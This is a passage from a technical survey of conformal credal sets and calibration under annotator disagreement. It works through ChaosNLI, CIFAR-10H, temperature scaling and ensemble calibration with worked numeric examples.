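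A counting argument explains why this works. Add the new item's score, which we cannot see, to the other 99. If the new item comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. In the first 90 of these ranks, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, so the set contains the annotator distribution with a probability of 0.90. In general,

P(p ∈ Q) ≥ 1 − δ

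where p is the new item's annotator distribution and Q is its credal set. With fewer than nine calibration items and δ = 0.1, k would be larger than n, and only the whole triangle would satisfy the guarantee.

The guarantee holds for any network, but only if the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. A threshold calibrated on ChaosNLI has no guarantee for ordinary NLI items, because Nie and colleagues selected its SNLI and MNLI items for disagreement. Switching to a different pool of annotators would also void the guarantee.

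The guarantee holds on average, not for each item. If a method covered every item in an easy 80 percent of the data but only half of the contested remainder, its coverage would still be 90 percent. Coverage also depends on which calibration items are drawn. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this variation. With 99 calibration items and δ = 0.1, long-run coverage lies between about 0.83 and 0.95 for 95 percent of calibration sets. With 500 items, the range is about 0.87 to 0.92.

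The coverage guarantee holds for any score, and a better score only makes the sets smaller. The same steps can therefore correct an ensemble's credal sets. One could score each calibration item by the furthest that any of its vote shares falls outside the members' intervals, then widen every interval by the 90th smallest score.

### Scores, coverage and set sizes

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) compared five scores on ChaosNLI. Three are distances between the predicted and the annotator distribution: total variation distance, KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move and how far. A fourth is one minus the inner product of the two distributions, 1 − Σ pₖqₖ.

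The fifth score requires a network that outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability over the triangle and can be narrow for one item and broad for another. The score is one minus the ratio of the Dirichlet density at the annotators' distribution to the highest Dirichlet density. This ratio resembles the relative likelihood of an ensemble member, except that the threshold comes from the calibration data.

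The experiment used 500 of the 3,113 items for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training, with ten random seeds. Average coverage matched or exceeded the target for all five scores at δ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The scores produced sets of different sizes. The table gives these sizes for three items at δ = 0.2, as a share of the triangle's area.

| Hypothesis | Total variation | KL | Wasserstein | Inner product | Dirichlet |
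|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The women is drinking water." | 24% | 18% | 28% | 36% | 6% |
| "People are screaming" | 33% | 20% | 33% | 41% | 47% |
| "The midair shot snaps at a boarder of snow." | 31% | 27% | 26% | 34% | 8% |

The total variation sets are hexagons with the same radius for every item, so their areas differ only where the sides of the triangle cut them off. A complete hexagon of radius d fills 6d² of the triangle, so the 33 percent in the table implies a radius of at least 0.23. If the true radius was close to this, the intervals were on average at most about 0.47 wide, with roughly 80 percent coverage. The relative-likelihood ensemble with 71 percent coverage had intervals that were on average 0.64 wide. The comparison is rough, because the conformal method's network learned from full vote distributions and the ensemble learned from sampled labels. But it suggests a fixed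 margin around one good prediction is hard to improve on for this dataset.

The inner product is a poor choice. For the prediction (0.10, 0.60, 0.30), the score is 0.48 for the annotators' distribution, 0.40 for a unanimous vote for neutral, and 0.54 for the prediction itself. With a threshold of 0.5, the set would include the unanimous vote but exclude the network's own prediction, and with a threshold below 0.40 it would be empty. The lowest score is always at a corner of the triangle, so every non-empty set contains a unanimous vote.

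For CIFAR-10H, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier used a network trained on the single labels of CIFAR-10. They used 9,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for testing. On one image, the network strongly favoured "cat" while people split almost evenly between cat and dog, and the credal set spanned a wide range of entropies.

Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, report exact coverage for the total variation score. At δ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, coverage was 90, 80 and 70 percent on CIFAR-10H, and 89, 79 and 70 percent on ChaosNLI.

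### When the votes are only an estimate

Calibrating on observed votes guarantees coverage of observed votes, not of the whole population's distribution. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier prove a bound that closes this gap. Suppose the score computed from the votes is within ε of the score for the true distribution, except with probability η. The set then contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the user adds ε to the threshold and calibrates at the stricter level

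(δ − η) / (1 − η)

For total variation distance with three labels and 100 votes per item, ε = 0.12 is enough for η = 0.05. At δ = 0.1, the stricter level is 0.053, which selects the 95th of 99 scores instead of the 90th. Using this higher score and adding 0.12 could increase the radius from 0.25 to about 0.4. With five votes per item, an evenly divided population gives a unanimous vote 6 percent of the time, so ε would have to be more than 0.5, which would make the sets almost uninformative.

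The correction may rarely be necessary. A reasonable network should be closer to the true distribution than to a noisy sample from it, so noise in the votes tends to raise the calibration scores, which enlarges the sets. In simulations with known distributions, the uncorrected sets reached their target in almost all settings, even with one vote per item. But the sets can be very large when there are few votes. For one simulated item, the total variation set filled the whole triangle when each distribution came from a single vote, and 6 percent of it with 100 votes.

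### Label sets and Monte Carlo conformal prediction

Conformal prediction more often produces a set of labels, such as {entailment, neutral}, that should contain the correct label with a chosen probability. If calibration uses majority labels, the guarantee applies only to majority labels. For example, if 60 percent of annotators choose entailment and 40 percent choose neutral, the set {entailment} counts as a success even though it omits neutral.

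In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on 1,949 dermatology cases with 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists ranked the conditions they considered plausible, and the researchers turned the rankings into a distribution for each case. Sets calibrated on the top condition, with a coverage target of 73 percent, contained on average only 62 percent of the probability in these distributions. Over many random splits, the shortfall averaged about 10 points.

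Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws m labels for each calibration item from its annotator distribution and calibrates on all of them. An item with a 60–40 split then contributes some labels of each kind. With 99 items and m = 10, the drawn labels have 990 predicted probabilities. At δ = 0.1, the method takes the 91st smallest as its threshold and includes every label whose predicted probability is at least that high.

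With m = 1, the usual guarantee of 1 − δ applies, but the result depends heavily on which labels are drawn. Larger values of m reduce this variation, but the proven guarantee falls to 1 − 2δ because ten copies of one item are not exchangeable with a single new item. For the dermatology target, δ is 0.27, so the guarantee is only 46 percent, though measured coverage was close to the full 73 percent. Stutz and colleagues also describe a version that nearly restores the full guarantee by reserving part of the calibration data for a correction.

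Covering more of the dermatologists' opinions increased the average set size from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) uses the Monte Carlo method whenever an item has several labels.

### From a credal set to a set of labels

A credal set can also be used to choose a label set. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) build a conformal credal set, then choose the smallest group of labels that has enough probability under every distribution in that set. In the earlier three-member example, the probability of contradiction never exceeds 0.3, so entailment and neutral together always have at least 0.7, and these two labels suffice if the required probability is 0.7. Combining the groups found separately for each distribution, as in the cautious list described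 earlier, would give all three labels.

Either step can fail, so their guarantees multiply. If the credal set contains the annotator distribution 95 percent of the time and the label set must hold 95 percent of the probability, the final guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. Caprio and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, on the dermatology cases grouped into three risk levels, and on three classes of CIFAR-10H. Coverage met its targets, and the label sets were smaller than the combined groups in most cases.

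Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues allow the label set to be random. For each item, they choose a probability bₖ of including label k. They minimise the expected number of labels, Σ bₖ, under the condition that

Σ bₖ pₖ ≥ 0.9

for every distribution p in the credal set. For a convex hull, it is enough to check the members' predictions, and a linear program finds the solution. With the three members from the earlier example, it always includes entailment, includes neutral with probability 0.85 and contradiction with probability 0.77, for an average of 2.62 labels. A fixed set would need all three. The drawback is that two users can get different sets for the same item.

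If the credal set contains the annotators' distribution, the label set covers at least 90 percent of the votes on that item, averaged over the random draws. An ordinary ensemble does not guarantee this coverage, so the researchers use calibration items to raise the 0.9 in the condition until enough items reach the target. The table shows their results on ChaosNLI, where the goal was to cover 90 percent of the votes on at least 90 percent of the items. The last row shows a rule that ignores the text and includes each label with probability 0.9.

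| Method | Items that reach the target | Average share of votes covered | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble hull, uncalibrated | 61% | 89% | 2.00 |
| Ensemble hull, calibrated on annotator distributions | 91% | 95% | 2.40 |
| Ensemble hull, calibrated on single labels | 90% | 95% | 2.35 |
| Averaged prediction, uncalibrated | 44% | 84% | 1.77 |
| Averaged prediction, calibrated on annotator distributions | 91% | 95% | 2.39 |
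| Conformal credal sets, δ = 0.1 | 98% | 92% | 2.69 |
| Each label with probability 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 2.70 |

Before calibration, the hull was better than the averaged prediction at reaching the target coverage, but its sets were larger. After calibration, the two performed nearly the same, so on this dataset the credal set gave no benefit beyond calibration. Conformal credal sets produced label sets barely smaller than those from the rule that ignores the text. Requiring the credal set to contain the whole distribution is stricter than necessary, because a label set can cover enough votes even when the credal set does not contain that distribution.

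On CIFAR-10H, the average size of the label sets built from conformal credal sets grew from 1.18 labels at δ = 0.3 to 6.55 at δ = 0.1. The jump probably happens when the radius exceeds 0.1. Any label could then have more than 10 percent of the votes, which is the most the set may leave out, so every label needs some chance of being included.

The guarantee also failed when the test images differed from the calibration images. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues calibrated the ensemble hulls on clean CIFAR-10 images and added noise to the test images. The share of images that reached the target fell from 90 percent with the weakest noise to 57 percent with the strongest, even though the average set grew from 2.6 to 3.6 labels.

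### What the guarantee costs

All the guarantees for annotator distributions require calibration data that includes such distributions. A calibration set of 99 items with 100 votes each takes 9,900 votes, and the network cannot train on those items. A smaller set takes fewer votes but is less dependable. On QualityMRI, which left only 31 images for calibration, conformal credal sets at δ = 0.1 had an average coverage of 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between splits.

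Training can still use single labels, as the CIFAR-10H experiment did, but calibrating on single labels is less reliable. This calibration worked for label sets on ChaosNLI, but only 52 percent of items reached the target on CIFAR-10H and 77 percent on QualityMRI.

Training members to a likelihood threshold requires no annotator distributions, but it does not guarantee any level of coverage. A user who wants to know the coverage at a given α still has to collect votes on some items, and could use those votes to calibrate the sets instead. Likelihood thresholds make most sense when no such votes are available, or when the main purpose is to compare items rather than to reach a particular coverage.

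### Whether the width measures ignorance

With a plain distance score, every conformal set has the same radius, whether the sentence is familiar or unlike anything in the training data, so we learn little about an item from the width of its set. Converting the sets into ranges of entropy makes the widths differ, but the differences depend on where the prediction lies. With two labels and a radius of 0.2, the prediction (0.5, 0.5) gives entropies from 0.88 to 1 bit, and (0.98, 0.02) gives 0 to 0.76 bits. Judged by the widths of these ranges, the confident prediction appears to involve about six times as much ignorance.

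Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier suggest dividing each distance by the entropy of the prediction plus a small constant, because errors on ChaosNLI varied more where the predicted entropy was high. Confident predictions then get smaller sets even when they are wrong, because the width depends on predicted disagreement. With the Dirichlet score, the network's output determines how broad each set is, and the sizes in the table above range from 6 to 47 percent. These sizes may not reflect how uncertain the network should be, and the researchers cite earlier work in which such networks misrepresented their ignorance. For an ensemble, a natural alternative would be to divide each distance by the spread of the members' predictions.

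The inner product score fails more completely. Every non-empty credal set built with it contains a unanimous vote, so the estimated aleatoric part is always zero, however much the annotators disagree. Caprio and colleagues use an equivalent score, and in two dermatology examples they found that all the uncertainty was epistemic. They explain that a unanimous vote for "medium risk" was still possible, but the score would give the same result for any image.

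Label sets are no easier to interpret. Walls and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the size of Monte Carlo label sets for radio galaxies and the entropy of a Bayesian network's predictions. They conclude that the two capture different aspects of uncertainty, and that the method is severely limited in astronomy because it is difficult to get many expert labels.

A wide set may also reflect a poor base model. If a network ignores the text and always predicts the average label distribution, conformal prediction still guarantees 90 percent coverage, but it needs a large radius. Stutz and colleagues used simple networks to recognise one or two digits in an image. The label sets reached their 90 percent target but were rather large, which they attribute to the networks' poor performance.

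The width of a credal set can be called epistemic uncertainty if that term means any gap between the prediction and the annotators' distribution, whatever the cause. But it is misleading to treat a wide set as a sign that the user should collect more data, since more data may not help a network that is too simple or overconfident. Sampling error alone would require a radius of almost 0.1 for evenly divided items with 100 votes at δ = 0.1, even if the prediction were perfect.

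Retraining on different amounts of data can help separate these causes. In a simulation with 1,000 calibration items, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier increased the training set from 10 to 1,000 items. The credal sets were very large at first and shrank considerably as the training set grew, which suggests that much of their initial width came from a lack of data. If the sets stop shrinking while they are still wide, the remaining width comes from the model or the votes.

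## Measuring and correcting calibration against the annotators

Many applications need a single predicted distribution for each item, such as an ensemble's averaged prediction, instead of a credal set. The usual test for such predictions is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives its top label, matches how often that label is correct. For example, 80 percent of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. When annotators disagree, the result depends on what counts as correct.

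### Expected calibration error

Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins, often 15 of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over these bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and 80 percent of them are correct, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 65 percent are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

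Most studies count a prediction as correct if it matches the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tested this practice with an oracle, an imaginary classifier that describes the annotators perfectly because it outputs the exact vote shares of every item. The oracle's top label is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 1, but its confidence is only the majority label's share of the votes (0.76 for the "Nothing changed" item). Its ECE is therefore one minus the average share of the majority label. This was 0.25 on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, and would be 0.05 on CIFAR-10H, where 95 percent of votes go to the majority label.

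A real model did better on this test. Baan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and measured an ECE of 0.14. They then applied temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes predictions less confident, and one below 1 makes them more confident. Temperature scaling doesn't change how a network ranks the labels, so a single network's accuracy stays the same.

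| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, scaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Scaling removed most of the ECE but reduced the distance from the annotators only a little. On an average item, 22 of 100 annotators would still have to change their votes to match the scaled prediction. A different temperature might bring the predictions closer to the votes, because Baan and colleagues chose theirs, 2.0, for its low ECE. Scaling also looks more effective when measured by KL divergence, which fell by more than half on the SNLI items when Zhou and colleagues rescaled their network to fit the votes.

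### Measuring the error on each item

Baan and colleagues recommend comparing each prediction q with the annotator distribution p of the same item. They propose three measures:

- The entropy error, H(q) − H(p), is positive when the prediction is more uncertain than the annotators.
- The ranking score is the share of items on which q and p put all the labels in the same order.
- The distribution error is the total variation distance between q and p.

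For the "Nothing changed" item, the prediction (0.10, 0.60, 0.30) has an entropy error of 0.34 bits and a distribution error of 0.16, and it ranks the labels correctly. The entropy error alone can be misleading, because it would be zero for (0.76, 0.04, 0.20), which has the right shares but assigns the largest to entailment. The ranking score ignores the size of the shares and needs a rule for ties, which Baan and colleagues do not specify. Almost every image in CIFAR-10H has ties, because several of the ten labels received no votes.

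RoBERTa's accuracy was 0.74 and its ranking score was 0.62, so on 12 percent of the items it had the right top label but the other two in the wrong order. Temperature scaling cannot correct that order. It changed the model's average entropy error from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain.

Scaling also made some good predictions worse. Suppose the annotators are unanimous and the network predicts (0.990, 0.005, 0.005). A temperature of 2 changes this to (0.876, 0.062, 0.062), and the distance from the annotators rises from 0.01 to 0.12. The same temperature can help on contested items, since it is the square-root change that improved two overconfident predictions for the "Nothing changed" item. Baan and colleagues found that after scaling, fewer items had very large errors, but fewer also had errors close to zero.

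To show how small the errors could realistically be, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated the shares among those 20 as a prediction. For the "Nothing changed" item, such a prediction would differ from the 100-vote shares by about 0.08 on average. RoBERTa's errors were much larger, with or without scaling. This baseline slightly understates the error because the 20 votes are among the 100 used as the reference. Comparing them with the other 80 would increase the distance by about a quarter, but it would still be far below RoBERTa's.

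### Scores that reward the true distribution

Baan and colleagues also state that their distribution error is a proper scoring rule. A score is proper if predicting the true distribution gives the best result on average, when labels are drawn from that distribution. Total variation distance does not meet this condition. Its distance from a single vote for label k is 1 − qₖ, so the average over votes is

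1 − Σ pₖqₖ

This is the inner product score, which made conformal sets favour unanimous votes. Suppose 60 percent of annotators choose one label, 40 percent choose the other, and the test draws one vote. The table gives the average score for three predictions, and lower scores are better.

| Prediction | Total variation distance | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
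| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.80 | infinite |

Total variation distance favours the prediction (1, 0), although 40 percent of annotators disagree with it. This bias shrinks as the number of votes grows. With two labels and 100 votes per item, the prediction with the lowest average distance is within 0.01 of the true share. The claim is therefore wrong in general, but the error matters little on ChaosNLI. On a dataset with one or a few votes per item, this measure would favour overconfident models.

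The other two scores in the table are proper. Against vote shares, the Brier score is

Σ (qₖ − pₖ)²

and the log loss is −Σ pₖ log qₖ, the same cross-entropy that networks minimise in training. Both also work with single votes. Replacing the vote shares with one random vote raises the average Brier score by 1 − Σ pₖ², whatever the prediction, and leaves the average log loss unchanged. The comparison between two models is therefore the same on average, though it is noisier with fewer votes.

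Brier score and log loss can still rank imperfect predictions differently. For the "Nothing changed" item, the confident prediction (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) has a better Brier score than a uniform guess (0.09 against 0.29), but the uniform guess has a slightly better log loss, and KL divergence gave the same ranking as log loss.

### Drawing the labels from the annotators

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep ECE but change what counts as correct. They draw each test label at random from the annotator distribution, repeat this 100 times and average the results. A user can then see how often a randomly chosen annotator would agree with predictions of a given confidence. Under this "annotator ECE", the oracle is no longer miscalibrated, because its confidence equals the share of annotators who agree with it.

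The draws are not necessary, since one can compare the confidence in each bin with the average vote share of the predicted labels. This is also safer, because when a separate ECE is calculated for each draw and then averaged, random gaps within the bins add up instead of cancelling. With about 1,500 ChaosNLI items, even perfect predictions would then have an ECE of 2 or 3 percent.

Tao and colleagues use a small artificial dataset with three clusters of points to show how misleading majority labels can be. Annotators agree on the two outer clusters, but in the middle one 70 percent choose one label and 30 percent another. Every point in the middle cluster has the same majority label, which hides the disagreement. The researchers trained a network on majority labels and then also fitted a temperature to majority labels.

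| | ECE against majority labels | ECE against annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| After scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |

The fitted temperature of 0.62 made the network more confident, which improved its calibration against majority labels. But if the clusters are of equal size, a network that is certain of the majority label is overconfident by 30 points on a third of the data, which gives an annotator ECE of about 10 percent. The scaled network's annotator ECE was close to this. Two other standard corrections, Platt scaling and histogram binning, gave almost the same result, so the problem comes from the labels rather than temperature scaling.

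### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

When the network's top label matches the majority label, raising its confidence always lowers the loss against majority labels. Only items where the labels differ keep the fitted temperature from falling to zero. The temperature therefore depends on how often the network picks the majority label, and hardly at all on how many annotators chose that label.

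Suppose every item has two possible labels, and 70 percent of annotators choose the more popular one. A network gives its top label a probability of 0.90 on every item, and its top label matches the majority label 95 percent of the time. Fitting the temperature to majority labels raises the confidence to 0.95, which requires a temperature of 0.75. But a random annotator agrees with the network only 68 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3), and lowering the confidence to 0.68 requires a temperature of 2.91.

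Tao and colleagues prove that fitting the temperature to majority labels gives a lower value than fitting it to vote shares when the network gives the majority label a higher probability than that label's share of the votes. On CIFAR-10H, the temperature for their ResNet-50 image classifier was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote shares. Both values are above 1, so ordinary scaling, which uses majority labels, lowered the classifier's confidence, but not enough.

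As in training, the majority label differs more from the actual split as votes per item increase. Tao and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10H that the annotator ECE of ordinary scaling rises with the number of votes.

### Choosing labels for the correction

The remedy is to fit the temperature to the annotators' votes, which does not require retraining the network. Tao and colleagues compared several kinds of labels on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, using half of the 3,113 items to fit the correction and the other half to test it. The table gives their results for RoBERTa-Large. It also includes Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that recombines all the logits with a matrix of weights.

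| Method | Labels for the correction | Annotator ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 27.79% | 0.650 | 1.384 |
| Temperature | majority labels | 10.55% | 0.537 | 0.886 |
| Temperature | smoothed majority labels | 4.16% | 0.522 | 0.873 |
| Temperature | one annotation per item | 2.82% | 0.519 | 0.862 |
| Temperature | vote shares | 3.22% | 0.520 | 0.862 |
| Dirichlet | majority labels | 11.55% | 0.535 | 0.889 |
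| Dirichlet | vote shares | 2.57% | 0.510 | 0.839 |

A single random annotation per item worked as well as all 100 votes. As in training, the optimum is the same for both kinds of label, and one number estimated from about 1,500 items varies little by chance. The small advantage of single annotations is probably noise, since the ECE of ordinary scaling had a standard deviation of 0.54 points over five random splits. Tao and colleagues tested single annotations only with temperature scaling, and a method with more parameters may need more votes. The annotation must also come from a randomly chosen person, because a label that an expert panel has agreed on would bring back the original bias.

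When no individual votes are available, one can apply label smoothing to the majority labels. Tao and colleagues set the amount of smoothing, ε, to one minus the average probability that the network gives to the majority label. If that average is 0.70, ε is 0.30 and the target for a three-label task is (0.80, 0.10, 0.10).

Smoothing worked well on ChaosNLI and on CIFAR-10H, where it reduced the ResNet-50's annotator ECE from 4.29 to 1.57 percent. But ε measures the network's errors and uncertainty, which can differ from the annotators' disagreement. In one test on skin images with simulated annotators, smoothing gave a temperature of 3.98 instead of the correct 2.68, and the ECE fell only from 17.0 to 15.5 percent. If even a few hundred single annotations can be collected, they are preferable to smoothing. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 items were enough for a stable correction.

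The choice of labels looks less important when judged by proper scores. Fitting the temperature to vote shares instead of majority labels cut annotator ECE by more than two thirds, but reduced log loss only from 0.886 to 0.862. The annotators' average entropy, 0.932 bits or 0.65 nats, is a lower bound on the average log loss. If the log losses are in nats, the remaining KL divergence is about 0.24 with majority labels and 0.22 with vote shares. The uncorrected network had a higher log loss than a uniform guess (1.10), and most of the improvement over it came from temperature scaling with either kind of label.

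The Brier scores agree with this, although they need interpretation. Tao and colleagues define the score against vote shares, but a uniform guess would then score about 0.3, far better than any method in the table. The reported scores therefore almost certainly compare predictions with single drawn votes. This adds the same amount to every row, so the differences between rows are still informative. Vote shares improve on majority labels by only 0.017.

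*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) reports much larger differences on ChaosNLI. In six tests, the Brier score was between 0.045 and 0.134 worse when the temperature was fitted to majority labels than when it was fitted to vote shares. In three tests on CIFAR-10H, the difference was only 0.002 or 0.003. The ChaosNLI differences probably reflect the choice of fitting data as well as the choice of labels. Dogah fitted the majority-label temperature on a separate validation set and the vote-share temperature on half of ChaosNLI, whose items Nie and colleagues had selected for disagreement. A temperature that suits ordinary NLI items would be too low for ChaosNLI even if every item had one right answer.

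Dogah's results support this reading. In five of the six ChaosNLI tests, the vote-share temperature also gave a lower ECE against majority labels, which would be unlikely if the two temperatures differed only in the kind of label. The sixth test, DistilBERT on the SNLI part, showed the expected trade-off, with the vote-share temperature improving the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but raising the ECE against majority labels from 0.091 to 0.130.

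Both studies found the difference on CIFAR-10H to be about 0.002, so the kind of label has little effect on the overall Brier score for an unselected dataset with little disagreement. Fitting the temperature to votes is worthwhile for contested items, and those votes should come from the same kind of items as the test set.

### Low calibration error from uninformative predictions

Annotator ECE avoids the objection to majority labels, but it still averages over groups of items. Suppose half the items have the annotator distribution (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.3, 0.7). A classifier that ignores the items and always predicts the overall shares, (0.6, 0.4), has an annotator ECE of zero, because 60 percent of annotators agree with its top label on average. Yet its distance from the annotators is 0.3 on every item, and its Brier score against the vote shares is 0.18, compared with 0 for the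 oracle.

Real corrections can have the same weakness. Tao and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a value from a rising step function. They fitted this function to the vote shares of the top label, the only label that counts toward ECE. For RoBERTa-Large on ChaosNLI, the annotator ECE was 2.65 percent, among the lowest of all the methods, compared with 10.55 percent for ordinary temperature scaling. But the log loss was 0.934, worse than with temperature scaling, so choosing between the two by ECE alone would have selected the worse set of distributions.

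ECE also understates the errors on single items, because overconfidence on some items cancels underconfidence on others in the same bin. Tao and colleagues grouped the ChaosNLI items by entropy and measured how far the confidence after ordinary scaling was from the top label's vote share. The average gap was 19 to 25 points and grew with the annotators' disagreement. ECE is useful for detecting general overconfidence, but a test should also include a proper score and, where there are enough votes, the distance on each item.

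A single temperature cannot correct a network that is wrong about which items people disagree on. Inoshita and colleagues fitted a temperature to each of their four language models to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions and the annotators' emotion labels. The table gives the average divergence in bits.

| Correction | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
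|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.453 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.546 | 0.562 | 0.572 | 0.449 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

Temperature scaling helped very little, even though it was fitted to the measure that the table reports. Here the isotonic regression adjusted each emotion separately, so it could correct a model that chose "annoyance" too often. Isotonic regression helped three models more than temperature scaling did, but made Qwen3-8B worse. All the results remained far above the 0.299 of the smaller model fine-tuned on the task.

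Training a network on annotators' votes can change how its uncertainty varies from item to item, which rescaling with a single temperature cannot do. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* finds that networks trained on human soft labels mirrored human uncertainty throughout training.

### Correcting an ensemble before or after averaging

Averaging the members of an ensemble makes predictions less confident. This helps if the members are overconfident, as they usually are on ChaosNLI, but it spoils the calibration of members that are already right. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove this for two labels. Their measure of overconfidence is the Brier score minus the value it would have if the predicted probabilities were correct. It is zero for a calibrated classifier and negative for an underconfident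 one. For an average of M equally weighted members, it equals the members' mean minus

(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²]

where pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to one of the labels, and E is the average over items. If all the members are calibrated, the average is therefore underconfident as soon as two of them differ.

To illustrate the effect, suppose the items fall into four equally large groups and the ensemble has two members, each of which has learned only half of what distinguishes the groups. The table gives the probability of entailment; the only other label is neutral.

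| Group | Annotators | Member A | Member B | Average | Average after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.725 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.05 |

Member A is calibrated, because the groups for which it predicts 0.725 have an average share of 0.725 (halfway between 0.95 and 0.50). The same is true of member B. But the average of their predictions is much less confident than it should be in groups 1 and 4, and has an annotator ECE of 0.11. Fitting a temperature to each member would change nothing, since each is already calibrated. Fitting a temperature to the averaged prediction gives 0.33, and the adjusted prediction then matches the share exactly in all four groups.

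Experiments confirm that the temperature should be fitted to the ensemble rather than to its members. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) finds that the best temperature for the ensemble is consistently lower than the best temperatures for the members. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared the two approaches on ensembles of four or eight networks. The table gives the ensembles' ECE with 5 percent of the training data set aside to fit the temperatures.

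| Dataset | No scaling | One temperature per member | One temperature for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| NCI1 (graphs) | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Covertype (tables) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AG News (text) | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Fitting a separate temperature to each member made three of the four ensembles worse than no scaling. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble got worse even though its members improved, with their average ECE falling from 0.012 to 0.009. A shared temperature was never worse than separate ones, but it clearly helped only on CIFAR-10. It made results worse on NCI1, where 5 percent of the training data is only about 160 graphs.

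A shared temperature can scale each member's logits before averaging or the averaged prediction afterwards. The order makes little difference to the quality of the average, provided the temperature is chosen for the ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt found nearly identical log loss and ECE with both orders. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) also finds only small differences, usually slightly in favour of scaling first. Scaling afterwards has the advantage that it cannot change the ensemble's top label.

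These experiments used benchmarks with one label per item, so none of them tested the result against annotators' votes. The same procedure should carry over. One averages the members' predictions on items outside the training set, then chooses the temperature with the lowest log loss against the votes, or against one random vote per item. The corrected prediction for label k is

qₖ = p̄ₖ^(1/T) / Σ p̄ⱼ^(1/T)

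where p̄ is the averaged prediction and the sum runs over all the labels.

The order matters more if the same members also supply a credal set. In the example above, scaling the members first gives the same averages but changes their predictions from 0.725 and 0.275 to 0.95 and 0.05. In groups 2 and 3, the interval for entailment then widens from 0.275–0.725 to 0.05–0.95. In groups 1 and 4, the members agree, so the interval is a single point, which matches the annotators only if the members are scaled first. Scaling first thus raises coverage from 50 to 100 percent and lowers efficiency from 0.78 to 0.55. Scaling afterwards leaves the credal set as it was, but the corrected average can then lie outside it, as it does in groups 1 and 4. A temperature chosen for the average does not ensure any particular coverage, so anyone who scales the members has to measure coverage again. (Whether some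 mixture of the members is calibrated is a separate question with its own tests.)

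## Indirect tests: calibrated mixtures, unfamiliar inputs and abstention

Most datasets have one label per item, so researchers can't check whether a credal set contains the annotators' distribution. Instead, they use indirect tests, checking whether some mixture of the ensemble members is calibrated, whether the model is more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, or whether it withholds the answers it would have got wrong. A method can do well on any of these tests even if its credal sets don't contain the annotators' distribution for most items.

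### Looking for a calibrated mixture

ECE usually checks only the probability of the top label. A stricter definition of calibration covers all labels at once. Among the items for which a classifier predicts the distribution s, the share with label k must equal sₖ:

P(Y = k | q(X) = s) = sₖ for every label k

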